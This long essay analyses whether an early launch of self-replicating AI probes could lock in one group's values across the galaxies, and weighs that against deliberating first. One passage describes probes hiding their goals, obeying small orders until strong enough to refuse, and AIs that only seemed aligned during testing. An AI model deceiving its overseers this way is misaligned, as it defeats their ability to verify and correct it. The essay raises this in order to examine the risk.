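The first group could prevent this by doing the same. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan already sends 40 probes to each galaxy at 99 per cent of light speed, to allow for losses to dust. If all 40 survived and landed evenly spaced across a galaxy's disc, their copies could reach every star in it within about 9,000 years, and a thousand probes could do it in less than 2,000. For distant galaxies, where most probes would be lost, the group would have to send many more. Careful planning by the first group would do much more to keep out a late rival than launching early would.

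Saving energy would make the first launch easier to overtake. Armstrong and Sandberg note that aiming at clusters or superclusters, and spreading out from there, could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. If the replicator landed in one galaxy of a cluster, its copies might need ten million years to reach a second galaxy ten million light years to the side. A rival that sent probes directly to the second galaxy could start millions of years later and still get there first.

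Another proposal is for the probe to gather matter and copy itself while moving, so that a wide front of copies would reach the whole galaxy at once. The probe could also carry a society of AI systems or simulated people to work on a better engine along the way. If it travelled at 99 per cent of light speed for a million light years and then sped up to 99.9 per cent, a probe that left home more than about 9,000 years later at 99.9 per cent would never catch up. Even a much faster design developed at home might therefore come too late to overtake the first probe.

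Speeding up by collecting matter along the way looks very hard for a probe already travelling near the speed of light. The matter between the stars is almost at rest, so it hits the probe at nearly the speed of light and slows it down. By conservation of energy and momentum, even a probe that turned everything it swept up into light and beamed it all straight behind would have to collect about 31 times its own mass to get from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed. Fusion converts less than 1 per cent of its fuel's mass into energy. Stopping to collect material would also take time, and a 0.9 per cent gain in speed would not make up for a detour that made the trip 1 per cent longer. The idea is more plausible for slower probes, since going from 10 to 20 per cent of light speed halves the travel time. Competition of this kind would also favour whichever probes expanded fastest, whatever else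 they valued.

### Holding what was taken

Being first matters permanently only under defence dominance, which means the first to arrive can keep what it has. Even then, owners might trade some star systems or give them away, but Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the outcome would still depend heavily on who owned what at the start.

Defenders may have the advantage because an invading probe has to carry its own means of slowing down. Its exhaust points towards the defenders as it brakes, which makes a surprise attack difficult. It then lands with a few grams of machinery, while the defenders can draw on the output of a star. At the growth rate in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, about 2.7-fold a year, a defender who landed ten years before the attacker would have roughly 20,000 times as much collecting area.

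An attacker could instead send missiles, which don't have to stop. A golf ball at 99 per cent of light speed carries about as much energy as a six-megaton bomb, and a guided missile could correct its course as it got closer. But the defender only has to push the missile off course, which takes far less energy than launching it. If the missile were aimed at the centre of the Earth, a sideways push of 20 centimetres a second one year before impact would make it miss the planet. The missile could steer back, but its fuel is limited, and a laser that burned out its sensors would leave it unable to find its target.

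A laser beam arrives without warning, and a galaxy-wide civilisation could make one very powerful. If it focused about a hundredth of the Milky Way's starlight on the Earth, the planet would receive enough energy to blow it apart in two or three thousandths of a second. But aiming from another galaxy is difficult. Someone in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to get here. If a habitat changed its speed by one kilometre a second just after the light they see had left it, it could be 17 light years from where they expected by the time the beam arrived.

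A careful defender would spread out over billions of mobile habitats on irregular orbits, each with its own store of hydrogen for fusion. An attacker would waste almost all of its energy on empty space and would not see the results for millions of years. Conquest would use more resources than the territory could supply, so even a ruler that cared only about gaining resources would do better to develop its own galaxy than to attack its neighbours.

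One of several weaknesses in that argument is that Dyson swarms, which everyone in this scenario needs, are easy targets because their stars move along predictable paths. A defender who gave them up would lose some energy and have to coordinate scattered habitats that took years to exchange messages. If the most productive structures are also the easiest to destroy, defence takes more resources than it seems to.

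Defence also depends on seeing the missile, and the earlier estimates suggest that a thin probe coasting between galaxies would be almost invisible. At 99 per cent of light speed, it would follow so closely behind its own light that if somebody on Earth saw it as far away as the Sun, it would hit about five seconds later. Defenders would need radar outposts far outside the galaxy, or dust clouds across the likely approaches that would flare up when something flew through them. Nobody knows whether such a network could keep working during a bombardment.

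The defender's advantage is also smaller over short distances. Between neighbouring stars, an attacker's information would be about eight and a half years out of date when the beam arrived, so the same one-kilometre-a-second change in velocity would move the habitat less than twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A missile launched from the nearest star at 99.9 per cent of light speed would arrive only a day and a half after the light from its launch. An early settler would therefore find it hardest to defend the nearby stars, which a later launch has almost no chance of reaching first.

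A settlement is easiest to destroy soon after the probe lands. If a probe reached the nearest star at 99 per cent of light speed, and people at home fired a missile at the same speed when they saw it land, the missile would arrive about eight and a half years after the landing. The settlement's collecting area would have grown only a few thousandfold by then, so the missile could probably still destroy the settlement, unless it had already sent copies to other stars. In Andromeda, a missile fired on sight of the landing would arrive about five million years after it, too late to destroy the settlement.

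The case against conquest also depends on the attacker wanting the territory. An attacker that hated the first group's values might be satisfied with destroying what that group had built. An attacker that already held a billion galaxies could accept far heavier losses than a defender that held only one. The case also depends on nobody discovering a weapon against which there is no defence. Physicists have considered vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If anyone could trigger it, being first to a galaxy would offer no protection.

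Defenders therefore probably have the advantage between galaxies, though this has not been proven, and their advantage between stars is much less certain. If defenders do have the advantage, the rest of humanity could not take back a galaxy that a fast early launch had reached. If attackers have it, humanity could retake the galaxy only by destroying whatever the first group had built there.

### Probes that hunt other probes

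The first group could act before anyone attacks, by spreading its probes quietly to every star and stopping anyone else from building there. In connection with the Fermi paradox, Armstrong and Sandberg discuss the possibility that an early civilisation's probes are already here and keep everyone else quiet. The probes would have to be programmed to prevent others from being built, and have enough of an advantage over latecomers to keep them from rebelling. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a single decision-maker could have set this programming without the agreement of a whole species, and that it might then never change.

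Probes guarding territory would have an easier job than an invading army. A newly landed rival weighs 30 grams and has no collectors, so established guards would have years to find it and would need very little force to stop it. But they must watch every asteroid around every star. Copying themselves makes this easy, though they would have to use much of the territory, or at least patrol it, to keep it empty.

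In the harsher "deadly probes" scenario, replicators seek out young civilisations and wipe them out. Armstrong and Sandberg think their results make this a less likely explanation for why we see no other civilisations. If placing probes everywhere takes few resources, almost no young civilisation would escape notice, yet we are still here and our location isn't special. Our survival is evidence that nobody has launched such probes within reach of us, but it doesn't show that they would fail if somebody did.

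Self-replicating probes might also turn on one another by accident. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers a copying error so large that the new probes no longer recognise their ancestors and treat them as raw material. It uses equations that biologists developed for predators and prey. In their simplest form, with $x$ prey and $y$ predators,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha x-\beta xy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\delta xy-\gamma y,$$

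where $\alpha$ is the rate at which prey multiply, $\beta$ the rate at which predators catch them, $\delta$ the rate at which catches turn into new predators, and $\gamma$ the rate at which predators die. When prey become scarce, predators die off faster than they multiply, and the prey recover. The study concludes that predators cannot remove enough of the other probes to explain why we see none, in agreement with an earlier model that followed the probes from star to star.

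The result is reassuring for the first group because it suggests that a mutant strain would not wipe out its probes. It is much weaker evidence that the probes would survive deliberate hunters. Predators in these equations starve without prey, but a designed hunter could run on asteroids and sunlight and keep searching after its targets became rare. If the rest of humanity sent such hunters after the first group's probes, the hunters would have to do what the guards do in every galaxy, starting after the guards had arrived.

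## How far the probes would keep the values they left with

Controlling a galaxy serves a group's values only if the machines there still have those values. The longest trips last billions of years, and copies of copies would do most of the building. Human institutions have a poor record of keeping their values over far shorter periods, because people die and each new generation has to learn those values again.

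*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would remove this weakness. Nobody can copy a human brain today, so a ruler's exact values die with the ruler. An AI system is software, and its owners can copy it exactly, goals included. They can store copies in many places so that no single disaster destroys them all, and use error correction to repair damaged copies. If the working systems change as they learn, the owners can restart them from the stored version. If someone designs a better successor, a fresh copy of the original can check it and reject it if its goals differ. The paper concludes that institutions run by AI could pursue almost any values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless a great catastrophe or a deliberate decision stopped them.

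### Copies that outvote errors

The simplest kind of error correction is a majority vote. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of each bit, and each copy has a chance $p$ of being wrong when the machine compares them. The vote fails only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3.$$

If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted, a majority vote fails about 0.03 per cent of the time with three copies and about 0.001 per cent of the time with five. After each vote, the machine rewrites the copies that lost, so errors don't build up.

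A settlement would have to keep correcting its copies for a very long time. Suppose it stores 100 terabytes, enough to record the connections in one human brain, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping on any given day. A single copy would become random noise within about ten million years. The table shows the results of a daily vote among the copies over ten billion years. The last column assumes a store at every star that probes travelling at 99 per cent of light speed could reach, which is about 10²¹ stars if each bright galaxy has as many stars as the Milky Way.

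| Copies | Chance that a vote on one bit fails | Wrong bits expected at one site | Wrong bits expected at all sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9 billion | 9 × 10³⁰ |
| 5 | 10⁻²⁶ | 29 | 3 × 10²² |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻³⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 400,000 |
| 11 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵² | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.001 |

Seven copies would almost certainly protect any one site, but there are so many sites that about a hundred trillion bits would still be wrong. Eleven copies would probably prevent every error. If the copies were stored as DNA, the extra four would add almost nothing to the payload.

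A coasting probe may not have enough power to correct its copies by majority vote every day. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the payload to be inert in flight, and argue that anything that can stay inert between stars can probably stay inert between galaxies. Errors would then accumulate until the probe landed and held a single vote. Even if a tenth of the bits in every copy had flipped, a vote among 101 copies would recover the file with about one chance in a billion of any mistake, and the copies together would weigh about a tenth of a milligram. But if half the bits had flipped, no number of copies would help, because each would be random.

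According to Science Frontiers, people replying to Tipler in *Physics Today* in 1982 warned that radiation could alter a probe's programs and drastically change its objectives. Voting among copies handles this threat well because radiation strikes at random. It does not protect against a fault in the voting program, which would damage every copy in the same way, or against someone with access who wants to change the text.

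A perfectly preserved text can still come to mean something else. The equal protection clause of the US Constitution has read the same since 1868, but courts allowed racially segregated schools under it until 1954 and forbade them afterwards. For a probe's goal to last, the system that interprets it has to stay the same too.

An AI's goals would be easier to preserve if they were stored separately from its knowledge. In today's AI systems, whatever goals they have are stored in the same billions of numbers as everything else they have learned, so further learning can change both. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument therefore relies on storing whole systems and consulting fresh copies of them. But a fresh copy knows nothing that has happened since the system was stored, so it has to trust whoever briefs it, and it may have to judge a successor much more capable than itself. The problem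 would shrink if technology eventually stopped improving, because nobody would need new successors.

### Two steps, but many generations of machines

Sending many probes from each launch site would also help the original values persist. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan has only two or three steps, so a settlement whose goals had changed would have few chances to found others.

But each step involves many generations of machines. To grow from 30 grams to half the mass of Mercury, a replicator must multiply its mass about 5 × 10²⁴ times, or 82 doublings. If the machines doubled once per generation, two steps would take more than 160 generations. If each machine instead made 670 others, the multiplier for collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, two steps would take about 18. A careful designer would therefore use high fan-out (many copies per machine) on the asteroid as well as between galaxies.

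The number of generations matters because hardware can deteriorate even when the software is perfect. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, compares a probe with a living cell. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein, so a faulty ribosome can build faultier ones. If their accuracy is above a threshold, the error rate settles at a steady level. Below it, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

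Kowald illustrates this with a simple model in which a probe's condition after $n$ generations is $S=q^n$, where $q$ is the share of function that survives each copying. The time needed to build the next probe is

$$T=\frac{k}{S-S_d},$$

where $k$ sets the overall pace and $S_d$ is the level at which replication fails. He assumes that each copying loses 5 per cent, that probes fail at 10 per cent of full function, and that the first replication takes 500 years. If stars are five light years apart and the probes fly at 1 per cent of light speed, settling the first 100 light years takes 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000. The process stops after 45 generations, 225 light years from home.

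Growth on the asteroid would then fail too. If the machines lost 5 per cent of their function at each doubling, growth from a 30-gram replicator would stall at about a billion tonnes of machinery, a tiny fraction of a swarm. The machines could get through 164 doublings only if they lost less than 1.4 per cent each time. If each machine made 670 copies, 18 generations at a 5 per cent loss would still leave 40 per cent of the original function.

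Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid the catastrophe, as living cells do, but thinks they would have no reason to, because quality checks take time and extra equipment, and people who live for a few thousand years at most would rather have quick results from nearby stars. This may be true of explorers, but a group that wants the whole reachable universe would gladly accept slower copying. Manufacturing errors also don't have to add up. Machinists make very flat reference plates by grinding three plates against one another in turn, without needing a flatter plate first.

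Kowald's trade-off suggests another danger. A line of machines that lost its quality checks would copy itself faster than its neighbours until its own errors slowed it down. But the swarm on one asteroid would probably be finished before such a line could spread far. A line that copied itself 1 per cent faster would less than double its share in that time. Even a 10 per cent advantage would multiply its share only about 300 times, so a line that started as one machine in a billion would still be less than one in a million. An error in the landed replicator would be much worse, because every later machine would inherit it.

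*A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) raises the more basic question of whether anyone has worked out in detail how to turn asteroid rock into finished machine parts without supplies from Earth. The metallurgist doubts that electrical insulation and chip packaging are possible without organic materials. Engineers call parts that a replicator cannot make for itself "vitamins", and a probe that depended on them would stop copying itself when they ran out. The metallurgist also questions whether materials could survive a journey of 10,000 years, and the trip to Andromeda would take at least 2.5 million years.

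Failures like these would not change the group's values, since Kowald's probes break down with their software intact. The universe would stay mostly empty, and others could still settle it later.

### Selection for speed

The most serious argument against the probes keeping their values is that, even if they work well, the successful ones will be those that care only about spreading. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, considers a wave of colonists moving outwards from star to star. Each colony grows and launches probes, its descendants do the same, and whoever lands first at an empty star gets it. Over many generations, the colonists at the front will be those that travelled fastest.

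His condition for the front is

$$\max\frac{x}{T}\quad\text{such that}\quad \frac{R}{C\,A}\ge 1,$$

where $x$ is the length of a hop, $T$ is the time from one landing to the next, $R$ is what a colony has gathered when it launches, $C$ is the price of a probe, and $A$ is the number of launches needed for one probe to survive. The fraction $R/(CA)$ is the number of successful successors per colony. If colonies at the front had two successors each, some could leave earlier, or build fewer and faster probes, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead and become the new front. This would continue until each colony had on average one surviving successor and was putting everything else it had into speed.

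Probes at the front would also have to be extremely tough. Hanson calculates that if probes are lost at a constant rate along the way, a trillion ordinary ones are only as useful as a million that can penetrate twice as far. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. A colony that stopped to build something lasting would lose its place at the front.

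This assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that colonies are free to act on the differences, that nobody can enforce claims to empty stars, and that the wave has run long enough for selection to have an effect. Hanson's argument needs many generations of colonists, but it doesn't depend on short hops, because his colonists fly much farther than the distance between neighbouring stars. He treats technology as fixed, which seems reasonable for a very old civilisation.

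High fan-out removes most of the empty territory that a faster strain would need to spread, because the original probes are already on their way to every galaxy. But this works only if those probes travel near the highest achievable speed. Suppose the first fleet left at 99 per cent of light speed, and a mutant strain in Andromeda began launching probes at 99.9 per cent. The mutants could reach a galaxy a billion light years from Earth four to nine million years before the original probe, depending on the galaxy's direction.

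Hanson thinks the most serious omission from his model is slower colonists. A second wave with different preferences could settle places the first had no time to use. If it travelled at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would reach less than half the volume that the first wave did.

The Reflective Disequilibrium post mentioned earlier argues that spreading happiness through space is little harder than simply spreading. It imagines the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with rich and happy lives, competing with the Locusts, who only want to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can keep pace by using the same probes and waiting until no empty galaxies are left before they start on the happy lives. A society would lose to the Locusts if it wanted to enjoy each star as soon as it arrived, or if it refused to build as fast as they did because it cared how its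 workers lived.

### Settlements that lose touch

The expansion of the universe prevents the home system from checking on most of its probes. Expansion limits how far a probe and its reply can travel in total, and the reply uses up nearly as much of that range as the outward trip did. With Armstrong and Sandberg's cosmological figures, a replicator that left at 99 per cent of light speed could get a message back to Earth only from within about 7.7 billion comoving light years, a distance that includes about a fifth of the galaxies it could reach. Nobody at home would ever learn whether settlers in the other galaxies had kept their values, and each settlement would have to rely on its own stored copies of them.

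Separate settlements might come to differ even if nothing failed. Hanson cites William Bainbridge's 1984 computer simulation of interstellar colonisation, in which selection appeared over relatively small distances. An article in The Debrief suggests that probes could vary as they adapted to different surroundings, and that parasitic ones might use inhabited planets to copy themselves. In Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres drew on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that colonising space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this "Hobbesian picture" largely flawed.

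People would probably diverge under these conditions, because they have children, die and argue. AI systems that restart from the same stored file need not, even if they fill the galaxy. The case for divergence is therefore strong for settlers who live much as humans do now, but weak for machines built to stay the same. Carl Sagan and William Newman expected selection to act before colonisation. In a passage Hanson quotes from their 1983 reply to Tipler, they argue that violent civilisations destroy themselves once they have powerful weapons, so those that last long enough to colonise the galaxy will be the least aggressive. But a single group could launch probes long before that selection had finished, and if its home civilisation then destroyed itself, the probes would be too far away to be destroyed too.

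Error correction and selection could both work as their proponents describe, because selection can act only if colonists differ. If one group launched everything, checked its probes' goals at each copying and sent them at nearly the top speed, the probes would hardly differ and the group's values would last. If several groups launched, the fastest would end up with most of the galaxies even if every group preserved its values perfectly. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Unlike rivals in a race, a lone launcher has that coordination from the start.

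If one group launches early, its probes will therefore probably keep the values they left with, provided that the group can build an AI that keeps a goal while it learns. Nobody has shown that this is possible even over a human lifetime.

### What the group puts on board

A group able to preserve anything would still have to decide what to preserve. The simplest choice is a fixed goal, such as filling every galaxy with temples or with the largest possible population. Only this payload locks in values outright, but it also locks in the designers' mistakes, because the system that protects the goal from damage would protect a badly written goal just as well. If the group had described happiness poorly, a fresh copy of the original AI would reject any successor that used a better description.

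The group could instead send a society of digital people who were free to change their minds. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond, using two kinds of carbon atom as bits, could store about all the world's data and the population of Britain. Storing ten billion people would take about 160 grams of diamond, or nearly 9 kilograms of DNA, so they would not fit in a 30-gram replicator unless they could be compressed. The group would have to choose whom to send, although others might follow by radio.

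Such a society might abandon everything its founders believed, but the launch would still determine who deliberated and which laws and beliefs they started from. If the same people woke up in four billion galaxies, they might reach billions of different conclusions, and the future could be more varied than if humanity had deliberated once at home. But everyone in it would descend from passengers chosen by one group, and anyone that group left out would have no say.

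Error correction makes it hard to build an AI that goes on reflecting on its values. An AI that rejects every change in its values will treat the conclusions of its own reflection as errors, while one that accepts changes needs a way to tell a good argument from damage or manipulation. The designers could protect the rules for changing values and leave the values themselves open, as many constitutions do with their amendment procedures. The launch would then fix those rules, including what counts as a reason, whose opinions matter and how long to think before acting. People who disagree about values often also disagree about these questions.

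A probe could also claim territory and wait for instructions, which it could receive with the radio telescopes MacAskill describes. This option leaves the most choices open, but the probe must still keep its goal of obeying for as long as humanity deliberates. The launch also fixes who may give the orders, and that might be only the group that launched the probe.

The designers also have to decide what a probe does if no orders arrive. It could wait for ever, leave the territory to others or carry out a default plan. A probe with a default plan would end up with a fixed goal if the people at home died out or lost the codes. A hasty group might not give this plan much thought, even though it could determine what happens to a galaxy.

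People outside the group would have no good way to find out which of the four payloads it had sent. Whichever it was, the replicator would start by mining an asteroid, building collectors and securing its surroundings, because it would need energy and a place to work whatever its goal. A replicator waiting to serve humanity and one with fanatical aims could behave identically for decades or much longer. The group could show inspectors one file before the launch and load another, or transmit new instructions later. Even if the inspectors saw the right file, they would have to predict how an AI would behave in a galaxy where nobody could supervise it.

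A test order might not reveal a probe's hidden goal, because the probe could obey small orders until it was strong enough to refuse. An answer from a galaxy a billion light years away would also take more than a billion years to arrive. Every group would have a reason to say that its probes were waiting for instructions, even if they weren't. The group could also be mistaken. If its AI had only seemed to share its goal during testing, error correction would preserve the AI's real goal.

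## What humanity would lose by a launch before it had deliberated

Suppose the launch goes as the group hopes, and its probes reach the galaxies, hold them and keep the group's values. How much humanity loses then depends on how much better it would have done after deliberating, and on how many galaxies would have become unreachable while it deliberated.

### What waiting costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost because starlight goes unused while humanity delays settling space. He took the roughly 10¹³ stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed that a planet-sized computer could use each star's energy to perform 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for a century, every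 century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Even if the settlers were all biological humans, ten billion to a star, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that avoiding existential disaster matters more than launching early, although numbers like these seem to favor launching as soon as possible. By his higher estimate, a delay of ten thousand years would mean 10⁴⁰ fewer lives. The same stars could support 10⁴⁶ lives over ten billion years, so the delay would lose only a millionth of the total, whereas a disaster that prevented settlement would lose all of it. Bostrom therefore estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. His definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, so a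 launch that filled the universe with bad values could count as an existential disaster even if nobody died. According to a reference page also called *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase to argue for caring about the long-term future typically mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion, not from delay.

Delay also puts galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord estimates that light leaving today could reach about 20 billion galaxies (a wider count than Armstrong and Sandberg's, which includes only bright ones), and that about three of them become unreachable every year, or one part in five billion. A century of delay would lose more than 300 galaxies, about one in 50 million, and ten thousand years would lose more than 30,000, about one in 500,000. The proportions are much the same for spacecraft at any speed above 2 per cent of the speed of light. In *The Precipice*, Ord rejects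 a "grand strategy of haste", arguing that the relative loss is what matters.

If the expansion of the universe stopped accelerating, humanity would lose no galaxies by waiting. If dark energy, which drives the acceleration, grew denser, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in what cosmologists call the Big Rip. Measurements allow only a small departure from constant density. At the edge of the range Ord gives, the standard formula puts the Big Rip more than 100 billion years away, so a delay of ten thousand years would hardly matter.

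Even the wasted starlight may be a small loss. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent as light. A civilisation that could exploit this would lose little by missing the light that shone before it arrived. One that mainly wanted to compute might choose to wait, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy in a colder universe. In 500 billion years the same energy could in theory do a trillion times as much computing, though other researchers have questioned the value of waiting.

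### When waiting pays

Let $q_0$ be the average value that a galaxy would yield if people launched now, with whatever values they happen to hold, and let $q_1$ be the average if they launched after reflection. If waiting puts a fraction $f$ of the galaxies out of reach, it is the better choice when

$$(1-f)\,q_1>q_0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{q_1-q_0}{q_1}>f.$$

The fraction on the left of the second inequality is the shortfall, the share of a galaxy's potential value that a hasty launch would waste. Waiting is worthwhile when the expected shortfall exceeds the fraction of galaxies lost to the delay. With Ord's figures, each shortfall below justifies a delay of up to the length shown.

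| Shortfall | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| One part in 5 billion | 1 year |
| One part in 500,000 | 10,000 years |
| 0.02% | 1 million years |
| 1% | 50 million years |
| 20% | 1 billion years |
| 50% | about 4 billion years |
| 80% | 10 billion years |

Anyone who preferred launching today to deliberating for ten thousand years, on these grounds alone, would have to believe that their values were within one part in 500,000 of what reflection would produce, and nobody knows their own values that precisely.

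Under the formula, two galaxies are worth twice as much as one, which not everyone accepts. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, goes through the main theories of how to value populations of different sizes. Totalism adds up everyone's wellbeing, which fits the formula. Averagism uses the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so the quality of life in the galaxies matters far more than their number. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. A galaxy that becomes unreachable is then no loss, except perhaps to people already alive who hoped to use it.

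Bostrom argues that someone who cares mainly about people already alive should want advanced technology quickly, because it might arrive in time to stop them dying of old age. But these people would gain nothing from probes that land in other galaxies after millions of years. A period of reflection could lead to their deaths if it also held back medicine. Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, quotes Ord's examples of steps to consider carefully first, which include genetically improving our biology. Delaying only the launches would avoid this risk.

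A hasty launch could also do more harm than good. Gottlieb describes a growing number of writers who fear that settling space would create astronomical amounts of suffering. If they are right about a particular launch, $q_0$ is negative and the shortfall is more than 100 per cent. Any delay, however long, would then be better than launching, because even an empty universe would be better than the result.

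### How far hasty values might fall short

Some people expect the loss to be small. They argue that anyone able to launch would probably also have AI advisers far wiser than any human, and so would choose badly only if they were in a great hurry or went wrong despite good advice.

A race between rival powers could rush the launch. Power could also go to people who don't want advice. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that dictators are more likely than most people to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. He also expects that people will be able to edit their own beliefs, so a religious zealot could choose to make himself incapable of doubt. Even with brilliant advisers and a thousand years to consult them, such a ruler could learn nothing from them about what he ought to want.

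AI advisers might also be bad at working out what humanity should value. It is hard to train a system on questions whose answers nobody can check, so AI could surpass people at nearly everything else and still be bad at philosophy. Nobody knows how likely this is. But even if the optimists are right, that is no reason to launch early. Consulting the advisers requires delaying the launch, and if they are as good as the optimists hope, the delay will be short.

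Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, is much more pessimistic about the people asking for advice. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* he argues that humans have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy, don't notice how bad, and fall easily for flattery and plausible arguments. He adds that much of what they want is status, which only some of them can have. He thinks several of these flaws would be hard to fix even with help from AI. Any group confident enough to launch on everyone's behalf would probably have the overconfidence he describes.

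One reader of Dai's essay imagines someone who decides that only happiness matters, sends out probes to convert the universe into matter that feels as much pleasure as possible, and only then finds that he didn't want this at all. People make similar mistakes in ordinary life. A student might train for ten years as a doctor to make her parents proud, then discover in her first month at work that she hates it. We have tested our values only in situations we have lived through, which don't include a universe full of engineered pleasure. Another reader adds that people often want things they don't enjoy, enjoy things they don't approve of, and approve of things they don't want, so a probe designed around only one of the three could get the other two badly wrong.

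The most extreme view is that a single probe with considered values could be worth more than a trillion without them. Only about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so someone who believed this should be willing to wait until we could reach just the 55 or so galaxies of our Local Group, which Ord expects in about 150 billion years. The view assumes that the best use of a galaxy is so specific that unreflective people would almost never find it, and that each further galaxy used that way adds as much value as the last.

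MacAskill partly supports the first assumption, since he thinks that human-directed futures that are equally easy to imagine today probably vary dramatically in value. But a dramatic difference can be far smaller than a trillionfold one. If a good future mostly requires that people be free, healthy and happy, a hasty launch by decent people might achieve half of what was possible. Avoiding even that shortfall would justify waiting billions of years if delay only meant losing galaxies. The size of the shortfall therefore makes almost no difference unless waiting is dangerous, in which case it matters a great deal.

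### What could happen in the meantime

Humanity might die out before it finished deliberating. If $r$ is the chance that it loses its future during the wait, waiting pays when

$$(1-f)(1-r)\,q_1>q_0,$$

and $r$ could be far larger than $f$. Gottlieb cites an estimate that humanity would last another 87,000 years on average if natural disasters were the only threat. At that rate the chance of extinction within ten thousand years is about 11 per cent, more than 50,000 times the share of galaxies that would slip away. This is probably too high, because the estimate extrapolates from the 200,000 years that humans have survived so far, and a species facing a much lower risk would have the same record. But the estimate also leaves out engineered diseases, wars and AI, which Ord thinks humanity must bring under control before the long reflection begins.

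If the 11 per cent figure is right, a group that believed its values were 95 per cent as good as considered ones should launch now. Extinction risk is a much stronger reason to hurry than the galaxies lost by waiting. Settlement reduces that risk, because people spread over many worlds are harder to wipe out. Gottlieb concludes that on a totalist view, anything that meaningfully lowers extinction risk has astronomical expected value.

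Protecting humanity from extinction, though, takes far less than a launch to every galaxy. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century to build, which is short compared with ten thousand years. Such a colony would survive an asteroid impact on the Earth, and a few settlements around nearby stars would survive almost any natural disaster. The danger of extinction is therefore a good reason to settle a handful of places while deliberation continues. It is a reason to claim the rest of the universe only for someone who thinks that humanity is about to destroy itself and the nearby settlements too.

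MacAskill thinks extinction would be a smaller loss than it seems, because another species or aliens might use the universe instead. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation. If nothing on Earth could, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent. If these replacements would do as well as we would, he suggests, preventing extinction might be worth 75 per cent less than it first appears, and the 11 per cent loss would shrink to about 3 per cent. But anyone who believes aliens would do as well as humans will find it hard to explain why one group of humans would do much worse than the rest.

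Aliens could also be rivals. Suppose that other civilisations lie a billion light years away in every direction, that they set out now, and that everyone travels at nearly the speed of light. If we also left now, we would meet them halfway. Each year of delay would move the meeting point half a light year closer to us, so waiting ten thousand years would lose us about 0.003 per cent of the territory we could otherwise have reached. That loss is tiny, though about 15 times the loss from cosmic expansion.

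Finding aliens might change what people want more than how much they get. Ord suggests that a civilisation that set out to bring life to a barren universe might instead want to protect life if it found simple organisms everywhere, or to talk with other beings if it found intelligent ones. Probes with fixed goals could not change their aims in this way, and they might be the first thing from Earth that an alien civilisation met.

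### Whether reflection would work, or ever end

Hanson's doubts go beyond the intrusive global coordination that a long reflection would need. He argues that a world that had prevented every large change for centuries would not be a neutral place to think about values. People would get used to a static society devoted to discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it, possibly forever. Felix Stocker similarly asks, in a passage of *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that Hanson quotes, why humanity would ever want to stop if it really could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophy project.

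If humanity never finished reflecting, it would lose nearly everything, so even a modest chance of that matters a great deal. The table compares this loss with the other losses from waiting ten thousand years. The table's one-in-ten chance of endless reflection is only an illustration.

| What humanity might lose | Assumption | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies that recede out of reach | Ord's rate | 0.0002% |
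| Territory that aliens reach first | Neighbours a billion light years away | 0.003% |
| Its future, through natural disaster | One chance in 87,000 each year | 11% |
| The same, if others would replace us | Loss 75% smaller | 3% |
| Its future, through endless reflection | One chance in ten | 10% |

A fixed end date would remove the veto, but it would also give anyone who preferred the default outcome a reason to stall until that date.

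Some of Hanson's critics attribute the disagreement to values. One of them, in a reply collected in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, points out that Hanson isn't trying to make the future good by present human standards, so he has no reason to like a plan with that aim. This may explain why the alternative worries him so little. But it doesn't answer his prediction that reflection might never end, which should worry people who share Ord's aims more than it worries Hanson.

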